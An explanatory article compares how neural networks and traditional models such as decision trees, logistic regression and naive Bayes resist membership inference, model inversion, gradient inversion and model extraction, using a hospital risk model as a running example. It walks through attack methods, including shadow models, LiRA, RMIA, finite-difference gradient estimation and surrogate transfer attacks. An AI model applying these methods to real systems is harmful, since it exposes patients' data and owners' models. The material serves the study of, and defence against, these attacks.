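# Gradient-based privacy and model-extraction attacks on neural networks and traditional machine learning

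## What are these attacks, and which models are being compared?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When the examples are records about people, the trained model can retain information about them. An attacker may try to extract that information to learn whether a particular person was in the training data or what that person's record contained. An attacker may also try to copy the model itself.

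Membership inference is older than its use against machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to work on released statistics and on genomic data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) credits Shokri and colleagues with the first such attack on classifiers, in 2017.

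Many of the attacks use gradients, which measure how fast a model's output or error changes when its inputs or parameters change slightly. Neural networks are trained using gradients, and they are often considered easier to attack than the older models that many hospitals and banks still use. Whether they are depends on the attack, the models being compared and the measure used.

### A hospital's risk model

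Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a person's risk of a heart attack within five years. It has records on 10,000 former patients, each with features (such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol) and a label indicating whether the patient later had a heart attack. Supervised training means searching for a function that predicts the label from the features.

The function contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function scores how badly the prediction for one record misses. The usual choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome: a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, and a probability of 0.60 costs 0.51. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

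$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here m is the number of records (10,000), x the features and y the label. The hospital would rather minimise the loss on future patients, but it can only measure the loss on the patients it has (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020, *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*).

Most of the problems start with that substitution. A model can lower its average loss by learning that high blood pressure is dangerous, or by fitting quirks of the 10,000 people in the file. Fitting those quirks is called overfitting, and it makes the model perform better on its training data than on new data. If the hospital's model predicts the right outcome for 98% of its training patients and 78% of new ones, its generalisation gap is 20 percentage points. The model's confidence scores, which are the probabilities it attaches to its answers, also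 tend to be more extreme for people it has already seen.

### How each model predicts, and what it stores

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with the function 1/(1+e^(−z)). A model with twenty features consists of twenty weights and the constant.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates the two outcomes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the records at or inside the margin or on the wrong side of it. In a linear SVM, the hospital can combine these records into one weight per feature. The more flexible kernel SVM measures a new patient's similarity to every support vector, so the model file contains those patients' feature values.

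Naive Bayes stores summary statistics on how common each outcome is and how each feature is distributed among patients with that outcome. It predicts by multiplying the matching probabilities, treating the features as independent of one another within each outcome.

The k-nearest-neighbours method involves almost no training. It stores all 10,000 records. For a new patient, it finds the k most similar records and reports the share of those patients who had a heart attack. With k = 1, a former patient is his own nearest neighbour, so the method returns his own outcome with full confidence.

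A decision tree sends a record through a series of yes-or-no tests (is the patient over 60? is systolic pressure above 140?) until it reaches a leaf. The prediction is the share of training patients in that leaf who had heart attacks. The model stores the tests and the leaf values. Without a limit on its growth, a tree can end up with only one training patient in each leaf.

Tree ensembles combine many trees, often hundreds, and the model stores all of them. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the records and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting adds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that remain. "Gradient" here refers to the gradient of the loss with respect to the ensemble's prediction so far.

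A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer, and usually ends in something close to logistic regression. A deep network has many layers. Neural networks store only weights, not the patient records themselves, but they may have thousands to billions of weights, and training adjusts these over repeated passes through the same records.

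All of these except the neural network count as traditional models.

### What the attacker can see

With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as through the hospital's public web form. Hu and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the model returns every confidence score, only the top few, or just the predicted label.

White-box access means the attacker can see the model's structure and parameters, and so can compute its gradients where they exist. A hospital that sends a model file to partner clinics gives them white-box access.

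The literature does not use the term "white-box" consistently, so two "white-box" results can rest on quite different assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, including the training data, and a grey-box attacker as one who has the parameters but not the data. Their discussion of membership inference drops the data requirement without saying so, which makes sense because an attacker who already had the training data would have nothing left to infer. Rigaki and Garcia also count an attacker who sees the loss gradients during training as white-box.

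### The five attacks

**Membership inference** is the attempt to decide whether a record the attacker already has was in a model's training data. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an employer who enters a job applicant's health details into a cancer centre's prediction service, concludes from the answer that she was a patient there, and hires someone else. An attacker can try this with only black-box access to the model. One simple method classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. Another method, which takes more computation, trains shadow models on similar data. The attacker knows which records were used to train these models and can learn from them how members and non-members differ. The attack succeeds to the extent that it separates the two groups better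 than chance.

**Model inversion** uses a trained model to infer hidden features of a record, or a typical input for a class. An attacker who knows most of a patient's record and the model's output for it might work out the missing cholesterol value. The attack needs black-box or white-box access, depending on the method. Because cholesterol is partly predictable from age and weight, the attack should count as a success only if it guesses better than someone who knows the same facts about the patient but has no access to the model. Inferring a typical input matters less for a hospital than it sounds. Rigaki and Garcia note that it is limited to classes made up of one type of object, such as photographs of one person's face. A typical input for the class "had a heart attack" would not describe any particular patient.

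**Training-data reconstruction** tries to recover actual training records from a finished model. It succeeds only if the output matches real training examples. The demonstrations that Vassilev and colleagues cite require a lot of access. One uses a network's parameters, and another assumes the attacker knows every training record except the one being recovered.

**Gradient inversion** has the same goal but doesn't need a finished model. It targets federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train one model together by sharing model updates but not their data. The attacker sees the parameter gradients that a hospital sends, perhaps by running the central server, and tries to reconstruct the patient records used to compute them. As before, the attack succeeds if the reconstructions match real records. NIST's index has no separate entry for this attack; the taxonomy's privacy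 section covers only leaks from models already in use.

**Model extraction** is copying a model, exactly or approximately, by querying it. It mainly harms the model's owner, though it may later harm patients too. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who has extracted a model can then mount attacks that require knowledge of its internals, so a good enough copy gives an attacker with black-box access something close to white-box access.

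Surveys also list property inference, which targets facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the ratio of women to men among the patients.

Researchers use the terms "inversion" and "reconstruction" inconsistently, which causes confusion. Rigaki and Garcia put both under "reconstruction", while Hu and colleagues use "model inversion" as another name for inferring sensitive attributes. Akther, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Review on Penetration Testing for Privacy of Deep Learning Models*, write that inversion lets attackers reconstruct "significant portions of the training database", but Vassilev and colleagues say the attack "cannot directly reconstruct the training data of the model". Vassilev and colleagues are more accurate, because inversion produces something that resembles the training data. Readers who mistake it for the data itself will think models leak far more than the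 experiments show.

### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct. Researchers usually test membership attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 50%.

The crudest attack classifies a person as a member whenever the model predicts that person's outcome correctly. On the hospital's model, it correctly classifies 98% of members but only 22% of non-members, the ones whose outcomes the model gets wrong. Its accuracy is the average of the two, 60%. In general, its accuracy is one half plus half the generalisation gap.

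Sixty per cent sounds like a leak. But the attacker has to work in a real population, say a city of one million adults in which the 10,000 former patients make up 1%. The attack flags 9,800 of them, along with 772,200 of the 990,000 other residents. Precision, the share of accusations that are true, comes to 9,800 out of 782,000, or 1.25%. Nearly 99 accusations in every 100 are false, and the attacker has gone from a 1% suspicion to a 1.25% one. (Accusing nobody at all would score 99% accuracy in this city.)

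Compare a cautious attack that finds only 5% of members but wrongly accuses just one non-member in 10,000:

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy on a balanced test | Precision in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction means member | 9,800 | 772,200 | 60% | 1.25% |
| Right about 60% of each group | 6,000 | 396,000 | 60% | 1.5% |
| Cautious attack | 500 | 99 | 52.5% | 83% |

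The cautious attack is barely more accurate than a coin flip, but it is by far the most harmful of the three for the 500 people it identifies.

Many attacks produce a score, and the attacker chooses the cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all cut-offs. It is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC includes cut-offs that no sensible attacker would use, it can hide an attack that works well at a strict cut-off. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate avoids this. The researcher fixes the share of non-members that the attack may wrongly label as members, perhaps one in 1,000, and reports the share of members it finds. Guessing would also find one member in 1,000, so even a few per cent is a serious result.

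Extraction needs a different measure, fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. Fidelity differs from the copy's accuracy at the task, and Rigaki and Garcia separate attackers who want a model that performs as well as the original from those who want one that behaves identically. For example, the hospital's model is wrong about 22% of new patients. A copy could be wrong about an entirely different 22%, so that it matches the original's accuracy but agrees with it on only 56% of patients.

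### The claim, as surveys word it

Surveys describe properties of neural networks that make leaks more likely, but they seldom say that networks leak more than traditional models. According to Hu and colleagues, models such as deep networks often have so many parameters that they have "sufficient capacity to memorize information about their training dataset", and they are trained on the same finite set of records tens or hundreds of times. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* lists overfitting first among the reasons the attacks work, and gives deep networks as its example of the complexity that causes overfitting. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a tendency of deep networks to memorise details of particular examples instead of general patterns. Akther and colleagues go furthest, blaming the "inherent memorization properties of deep neural networks"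 and adding that networks leak through outputs, gradients, confidence scores and internal representations. However, they explicitly contrast networks with "classical software applications", not with traditional models such as logistic regression.

These are fair reasons to expect leakage, but they don't compare neural networks with traditional models. A decision tree with one patient per leaf has also memorised its training data about as thoroughly as a model can. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Feldman that memorising training labels is necessary for near-optimal accuracy, and they state it for machine learning in general. Overfitting doesn't settle the comparison either. Rigaki and Garcia report a proof by Yeom and colleagues that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. The effect is reversed for model extraction, where models with a larger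 generalisation gap are harder to steal.

The claim is easier to test once its two parts come apart.

One part of the claim is that gradients make attacks stronger. Rigaki and Garcia write that access to parameters and gradients "allows for more effective white-box membership inference attacks". This claim is about what the attacker can see, so the way to test it is to attack the same network with and without its gradients. The test doesn't require a traditional model.

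The other part of the claim is that networks leak more than traditional models. Testing this requires training a network and a traditional model on the same records and giving the attacker the same access to both. Either part could be true without the other. Gradients might strengthen an attack on a network that still leaks less than an overfitted decision tree, or a network might leak badly through its confidence scores alone, with gradients adding nothing.

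On gradients, Rigaki and Garcia cite a 2019 study of white-box attacks by Nasr and colleagues. They also report two findings about neural networks. Nasr and colleagues found that, of two networks with the same generalisation error, the one with more parameters leaked more. That finding compares large networks with small ones, not with traditional models. Truex and colleagues did compare types of model, and found naive Bayes less susceptible to membership inference than neural networks or decision trees, which are also traditional models.

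The same survey also gives some support to the opposite view. Some models leak because of how they are built. SVMs, for example, store training points. Linear classifiers are relatively easy to reverse-engineer from enough input-output pairs, while "simple attacks are not feasible" against deep networks.

Some of neural networks' reputation for vulnerability also comes from how often researchers have attacked them. Rigaki and Garcia say that the vast majority of attack papers on supervised learning target deep networks, and Vassilev and colleagues say much the same of membership inference five years later. That focus would produce a long list of successful attacks on networks whether or not trees are less vulnerable. Truex and colleagues, among the exceptions, attacked several model types on several datasets and found that vulnerability varied with both the model type and the data, so a ranking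 based on a single dataset is hard to trust.

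## Why would gradients help an attacker, and which models have them?

Several of the attacks involve searching for particular inputs. To find a typical input for a class, an attacker looks for feature values that the model scores highly for that class. To copy a model, an attacker may look for the points where its answer changes. An attacker who sees only predictions has to try an input, check the prediction and try another. The input gradient measures how fast the output rises or falls as each feature increases, so an attacker who has it can tell which features to change, in which direction, and roughly how much the output will change.

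### Calculating an input gradient

Consider a logistic regression with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and no constant. For the input (1, 1) the total z is 1 and the output f is 0.731. The function that turns z into a probability has a slope of f(1−f), and z changes by one weight for each unit of a feature. Multiplying the two gives the input gradient:

$$\nabla_x f = f(1-f)\,w = 0.731\times 0.269\times(2,-1)\approx(0.393,\,-0.197)$$

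Raising the first feature by 0.1 should therefore add about 0.039 to the output, but it adds 0.037 because the curve flattens. A step of length 0.5 in the gradient's direction raises the output from 0.731 to 0.893, more than any other step of that length would. The attacker then recalculates the gradient and steps again.

An attacker interested in a particular label uses the gradient of the loss instead. If the true outcome is 1, that gradient is (−0.538, 0.269), which points the opposite way from the output's gradient because the loss falls as the output rises. Parameter gradients are a separate quantity that matters mainly for membership inference and federated learning.

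For a neural network the calculation has more links in the chain. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work it out for a network with one hidden layer:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Here δ_k is the output of hidden unit k, v_ki is the weight from feature i to that unit, and w_k is the weight from the unit to the final output. The factor f(1−f) is the same as in logistic regression, but the sum replaces the fixed weight and varies with the input. Anyone with the model file can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. This takes a few times as much computation as a prediction, whether the model has 20 features or 200,000.

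### Why more features make gradients more valuable

A blind search that tries ten values of each feature takes 100 queries on a model with two features, but 10^20 on a hospital model with 20. Taking small random steps works better, but it also becomes less effective as features are added. A step in a random direction typically achieves about 1/√d as much as a step of the same size along the gradient, where d is the number of features. That is 71% with two features, 22% with 20, and under 4% with the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

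A gradient contains d numbers and a prediction only one, so replacing a gradient should take about d predictions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, proved that in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, a search using only values needs d times as many queries as one using gradients, even if it combines exact answers cleverly. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, had earlier found that the error left after a given number of queries is √d times larger without gradients. Because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, removing the extra error also takes d times as many queries. Both results apply to convex functions, which have a single valley. A neural network's output is not convex in its inputs,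 so for networks the results are only a guide.

Sometimes the attacker can compute the model's parameters directly, without searching. In the example above, dividing the gradient by f(1−f) gives the weights, 2 and −1, and the output then gives the constant. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, note that for a logistic regression on MNIST, one gradient and one prediction identify weights that would otherwise take 784 predictions. They also trained copies of several image classifiers, with and without gradients. Gradients helped most against the traditional model, logistic regression, where they cut the number of queries about 1,000-fold, compared with about 100-fold for small networks and 10-fold for two deep networks.

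An attacker can sometimes get gradients without the model file, because some services return them as explanations of a prediction, such as a heat map of the pixels that mattered. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, argues that the label "black-box" obscures this access. In one experiment it describes, an attacker who couldn't see an image network's parameters needed 20 million queries to copy it with 81% accuracy using predictions alone, and 2.5 million when the service also returned gradients.

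### Smooth models and stepped models

A decision tree might output 0.9 when the first feature exceeds 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. At (1, 1) the output is 0.9, and no small change to either feature alters it. The gradient is (0, 0) everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so an attacker who relies on following it can't tell which way to change the features.

The tree is still easy to attack. If the feature runs from 0 to 1, the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the threshold to within 0.001. Larger trees take more work because the attacker also has to find which features matter and where.

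Tree ensembles, including gradient boosting, are step functions too, because adding or averaging step functions produces another step function. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes how a boosted model adds up one leaf value from each tree and converts the total into a probability, using the same function as logistic regression. The "gradient" in the name is taken with respect to the ensemble's prediction, not the patient's features. Suppose the trees so far give a probability of 0.6 to a patient who did have a heart attack. Raising that patient's total would reduce the loss at a rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so 0.4 becomes the next tree's target for that patient. That number can't be used to work out how the prediction would change if the patient's blood pressure were higher.

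| Model | Input gradient | Useful to an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | f(1−f) times the weights | Yes, though tiny when the model is very confident |
| Linear SVM | The weights, for the score before thresholding | Yes |
| SVM with a smooth kernel | A weighted sum over the support vectors | Yes, but may fade far from the support vectors |
| Naive Bayes with bell-curve features | Smooth in every feature | Yes |
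| Neural network | Chain rule through the layers | Usually |
| Decision tree, random forest, gradient boosting | Zero between thresholds | No |
| k-nearest neighbours | Zero until one neighbour replaces another | No |

Depth has little to do with it. Logistic regression amounts to a network with a single layer, and it has a useful gradient, while a tree thirty levels deep does not. Biggio and colleagues' method works on any classifier with a differentiable score, and they applied it to SVMs as well as networks. For the common radial kernel, in which similarity fades smoothly with distance, each support vector x_i contributes a term proportional to

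$$-2\gamma\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}(x-x_i)$$

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades. Each term is an arrow along the line between the input and an actual training record.

An attacker needs a slope that isn't zero, so "differentiable" is a slightly loose term for models with useful gradients. A decision tree is differentiable almost everywhere, but its derivative is zero. Many neural networks use units that output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks have kinks where no derivative exists, but between the kinks the slope is usually not zero.

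Researchers also disagree about whether SVMs are differentiable. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists them as non-differentiable, but its attack on a linear SVM moves inputs along the model's weight vector, which is the gradient of its score.

Most research on attacking models without gradients concerns evasion, which means changing an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Evasion isn't a privacy attack, but it poses a similar search problem. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the search as an integer program, a standard form for problems with discrete choices, and found boosted trees and random forests "extremely susceptible". Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, found a method that can be thousands of times faster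 than integer programming. It searches combinations of leaves by changing one tree's leaf at a time. Without a gradient, the attacker needs a different algorithm, but it can be quick for someone who has the model file.

### Getting round a missing gradient

A gradient can be missing because the model has none, or because the attacker has only black-box access and can't see it. In the second case the attacker can estimate it by finite differences, which means nudging one feature at a time and watching the output:

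$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h}$$

Here h is a small step and e_i means that only feature i changes. In the logistic regression example, with h = 0.01, three queries give an estimate of (0.391, −0.197), and the true gradient is (0.393, −0.197). With d features, one estimate takes d + 1 queries. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also gives a symmetric version that moves each feature both up and down, which is usually more accurate but takes 2d queries.

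Estimating one gradient of the hospital model would take only 21 queries. For a standard image classifier, it takes 268,204, according to *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced an early attack of this kind, describes the basic version as impractical for large models and updates only some of the pixels at a time.

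An attacker often needs only a rough gradient for evasion, where any wrong answer will do. Ilyas and colleagues gave an attacker the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixels and random signs for the rest, and a single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Their full attack uses the fact that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, as do successive steps. Its successful runs averaged about 1,100 queries when the attacker could change every pixel slightly, less than 1% of the queries needed to compute one exact gradient. An attacker who wants exact weights or an exact patient record needs more precision.

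Finite differences also depend on what the service returns. If the example model rounds its output to two decimals, all three queries return 0.73 and the estimated gradient is zero. The attacker can take larger steps, but the estimate becomes less accurate. If the service returns only a label, every model, even a neural network, looks like a step function to the attacker.

Finite differences can't find a gradient that doesn't exist. On the example tree at (1, 1), they correctly return zero. At 0.495, just below the threshold, a step of 0.01 crosses it and gives a "slope" of 70, which is an artifact of the step size. But more general gradient-free searches do work. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports one that fooled boosted models of 200 trees with barely visible changes to images.

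An attacker who can't get the target's gradients can also train a smooth surrogate model on the target's answers, compute the surrogate's gradients, and hope they work on the target. Papernot and colleagues did this to image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only the labels the services returned. They started with 100 digit images and used the surrogate's gradients to choose further queries. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96% of the inputs made on the surrogate and Google's misclassified 89%, with fairly large changes to the pixels. Computing one full gradient by finite differences would have taken 785 queries on these images and required the services' scores. Training the surrogate took only slightly more queries, and the attacker could then compute as many gradients from it as needed.

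Attacks that use another model's gradients also work on decision trees. In a separate test, Papernot and colleagues found that a decision tree misclassified 87% of the inputs they had crafted against a logistic regression, while a neural network never misclassified more than 38% of the inputs crafted against any model. The tree was also the hardest model to imitate. A surrogate network matched only 48% of its answers, compared with at least 77% for the other types, but even a poor copy can be good enough to use in an attack.

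*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies three things that help an attack succeed when it uses a surrogate model's gradients: large input gradients in the target, a small angle between the surrogate's gradients and the target's, and a surrogate whose loss is stable. Simple models tend to make better surrogates because their loss is more stable. Linear surrogates have limits against random forests, though. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) attacked random forests with gradients from a logistic regression and found that many small steps did no better than one large one, with the forest's accuracy on small colour photographs at 40.3% either way.

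Making a network's gradients unreliable doesn't protect it much either. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising the usual loss, which left them with small, erratic gradients. One such network kept 56% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, compared with 5% for an ordinary network. But its accuracy fell to 8% on inputs crafted using an ordinary network's gradients.

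### Other explanations for networks' exposure

Gradients are only one of the reasons people give for expecting networks to leak more. The surveys of membership inference and memorisation also blame networks' capacity, their memorisation of individual records, and repeated training on the same data. A further candidate is the detail in what a model returns. These explanations lead to different expectations:

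| Proposed cause | Why it might matter | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The attacker can search in the right direction | Attacks on the same network improve with gradient access, and smooth traditional models share the weakness |
| Capacity | A large model can fit each record separately | Leakage rises with size, in trees as well as networks |
| Memorisation | The model retains details that don't follow from the general pattern | Unusual and mislabelled records leak most, even when the generalisation gap is small |
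| Repeated passes | Each pass fits the same records more closely | Leakage grows during training, and stopping early reduces it |
| Rich outputs | Exact scores carry more information than a label | Returning only labels reduces leakage for every type of model |

Capacity and memorisation are hard to separate because a model needs capacity to memorise. The best way to tell them apart is to look at which records leak. Oksuz and colleagues report that membership attacks using explanations repeatedly show more leakage for outliers and difficult examples, which is consistent with memorisation. They warn that averaging across records can hide this pattern.

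Traditional models help to separate the remaining explanations. Training a logistic regression usually takes many passes over the data, but the hospital's version has only 21 parameters. One-nearest-neighbour makes no repeated passes and stores every record. Logistic regression should therefore leak more than one-nearest-neighbour if repeated passes are the main cause, and less if the main cause is capacity or memorisation. Gradient boosting revisits the same records for hundreds of rounds and can grow very large, so it should leak about as readily as a neural network under either explanation.

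Whoever runs a service partly chooses how much its outputs reveal, and gradients are just one example of a rich output. Oksuz and colleagues describe a membership attack on a model of brain-wave recordings whose accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when the service also returned counterfactuals, which are nearby inputs that would have received a different prediction. A service can return counterfactuals for decision trees as well as neural networks.

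Of the five causes, only the presence of gradients distinguishes nearly every network from all trees. If overgrown trees reveal membership as readily as networks trained on the same records, membership inference doesn't depend on gradients.

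## Do neural networks reveal who was in the training data more than traditional models do?

On tabular data, neural networks usually reveal less about who was in the training data than decision trees do. When researchers attack several types of model trained on the same data, trees and tree ensembles tend to leak the most and naive Bayes the least. Neural networks that classify photographs can leak a great deal, but traditional models are rarely accurate enough at that task to replace them.

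The attacks behind these results need only a model's outputs, so a tree's lack of a useful gradient doesn't protect it.

### How the attacks work

The simplest attack using a model's confidence scores is the loss threshold, which labels a record a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low enough. This method can mistake people who are easy to predict for members. Almost any model will give a healthy 25-year-old a tiny risk of a heart attack, whether or not that person was in the training data. The method can also miss an unusual patient who was in the training data, because the model's loss on that patient can still be fairly high. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks used one threshold for every record, and that attacks work much better with a separate threshold for each record.

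Shadow models give the attacker examples to learn from. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the method:

1. Collect or invent records that resemble the training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different parts of those records, using the same algorithm or online service as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with other records, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
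4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart, then apply it to the target's output for the person in question.

An attacker with no real data can invent records by querying the target. Starting from a random record, the attacker changes a few features at a time and keeps the changes that make the model more confident. Against one Google-trained model, this took about 156 queries per invented record. The resulting attack had 90% precision, compared with 94% using real data, but it found only 53% of members instead of 99%.

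The shadow models don't have to be the same type as the target. Truex and colleagues attacked a decision tree using logistic regressions as shadow models and were right 90.5% of the time, about as often as when the shadow models were also decision trees.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which uses shadow models to judge each record separately. The attacker trains many of them, half with the target record and half without it. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the record's true label and converts it into a score, φ = ln(p/(1−p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. The scores from the "in" models and the "out" models each form a roughly bell-shaped curve, which a mean μ and a variance σ² describe. The attacker then compares how likely the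 target model's score is under each curve:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other test finds more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the two curves are correct.

Here is an invented example with two patients, in which every curve has a standard deviation of 1:

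| | Unusual patient | Typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, models trained without the patient | 0 | 3.0 |
| Mean score, models trained with the patient | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Target model's probability for the true outcome | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Target model's score φ | 2.20 | 3.48 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 8.1 | 1.08 |

A loss threshold would rank the typical patient as the likelier member, because the model gives that patient's true outcome a higher probability. LiRA ranks the unusual patient as likelier, because models trained without that patient tend to give the true outcome a probability of about 0.5. A probability of 0.90 therefore suggests that the unusual patient was in the training data.

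If the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the unusual patient is a member, a ratio of 8.1 raises it to only 7.6%. If the target had given a probability of 0.99, the ratio would have been about 10,800 and the chance would have risen to 99%.

LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train new models for each person. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that takes less computation and doesn't need the "in" curve. It measures only how unlikely the target's score would be if the model had been trained without the record.

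*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) introduced RMIA, which further reduces the number of extra models an attacker needs. Suppose the target model gives a patient's true outcome a probability of 0.90 and the attacker's own models give it an average of 0.60, a ratio of 1.5. RMIA calculates the same ratio for many other people. The patient's score is the share of those people whose ratio is smaller by at least a chosen factor. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 with one extra model, compared with 0.53 for LiRA. With 254 extra models, both reached 0.72.

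Judging each record separately matters most when few false positives are allowed. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.76 for a loss threshold. But at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the loss threshold found only 0.01% of members, no better than guessing, while LiRA found 10.9%.

### Google's and Amazon's models

Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, two online services that trained models for customers. They had each service train a model on 10,000 shoppers' purchase histories to sort shoppers into 100 types. Their introduction reports a median attack accuracy of 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's, but the results section gives these numbers as median precision across the 100 classes. The attack also identified nearly every shopper in the training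 data, so its accuracy was probably somewhat higher.

Shokri and colleagues didn't know which algorithm either service used, so the 20-point difference can't be evidence about how neural networks compare with traditional models. Amazon's model may have been a logistic regression, which would make this an early comparison between model types. But the settings customers could change, the number of passes over the data and the strength of a penalty on large weights, suit both logistic regression and neural networks.

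The experiment does show that overfitting alone doesn't determine leakage. Amazon's default model correctly classified 94% of its training records and 47% of new ones, a gap of 47 points. Google's model had a gap of 34 points, yet leaked more. When Shokri and colleagues raised the number of training passes on Amazon's service from 10 to 100, the gap grew slightly and the attack's median precision rose from 74% to 84%, even though they also strengthened the penalty on large weights. They concluded that more overfitting means more leakage, but only among models of the same type.

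The number of classes also made a large difference. The attack's precision against Google's models of the purchase data rose from 50.5% with two classes to 93.5% with 100. Its precision was 50.3%, essentially no better than guessing, against a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. That model had hardly overfitted, and with two classes it returns only one independent number, since the two probabilities add up to one. The hospital's heart-attack model also has two classes, so it would be a harder target than most models studied in this literature.

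Shokri and colleagues also trained their own networks and varied how much detail the networks returned. On the purchase data, the attack was right 92% of the time using every confidence score and 66% using only the predicted label. For a network trained on Texas hospital stays, the same restriction reduced the attack's accuracy from 83% to 73%. Detailed outputs therefore account for only part of the leakage from networks.

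### Several types of model on the same data

Truex and colleagues used shadow models to attack four traditional models on seven datasets, with random samples of 10,000 records. They set their results beside earlier figures for networks. The table shows precision in per cent, and guessing gives 50:

| Dataset | Decision tree | "Network" | Logistic regression | k-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
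| Adult (census income) | 55.49 | 50.30 | 50.13 | 51.39 | 50.22 |
| MNIST (digits) | 56.66 | 51.70 | 53.25 | 50.44 | 50.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 83.94 | 78.00 | 70.25 | 65.99 | 50.03 |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 73.85 | 55.00 | 64.56 | 53.53 | 50.61 |
| Purchases, 20 classes | 81.94 | 59.00 | 75.85 | 55.36 | 50.79 |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 88.88 | 86.00 | 81.61 | 58.19 | 52.08 |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 92.19 | 93.50 | 83.78 | 60.11 | 54.93 |

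The decision tree leaks most on six of the seven datasets. However, the figures in the "network" column match those of Shokri and colleagues, and all but the CIFAR-10 figure come from Google's service, whose models may not have been neural networks. The CIFAR-10 figure, 78%, comes from a neural network trained on only 2,500 images. When the same kind of network was trained on 10,000 images, the median precision was 72%, which is closer to the figure for logistic regression than to the figure for the tree.

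The "network" beats the tree in only one of the Google rows. Shokri and colleagues also attacked their own network, trained on purchase data with 100 classes, and achieved 87% precision, below the tree's 92%. The two teams sampled the data and built their attacks separately, so small differences between their results mean little. The comparison among the four traditional models is more reliable because one team ran it.

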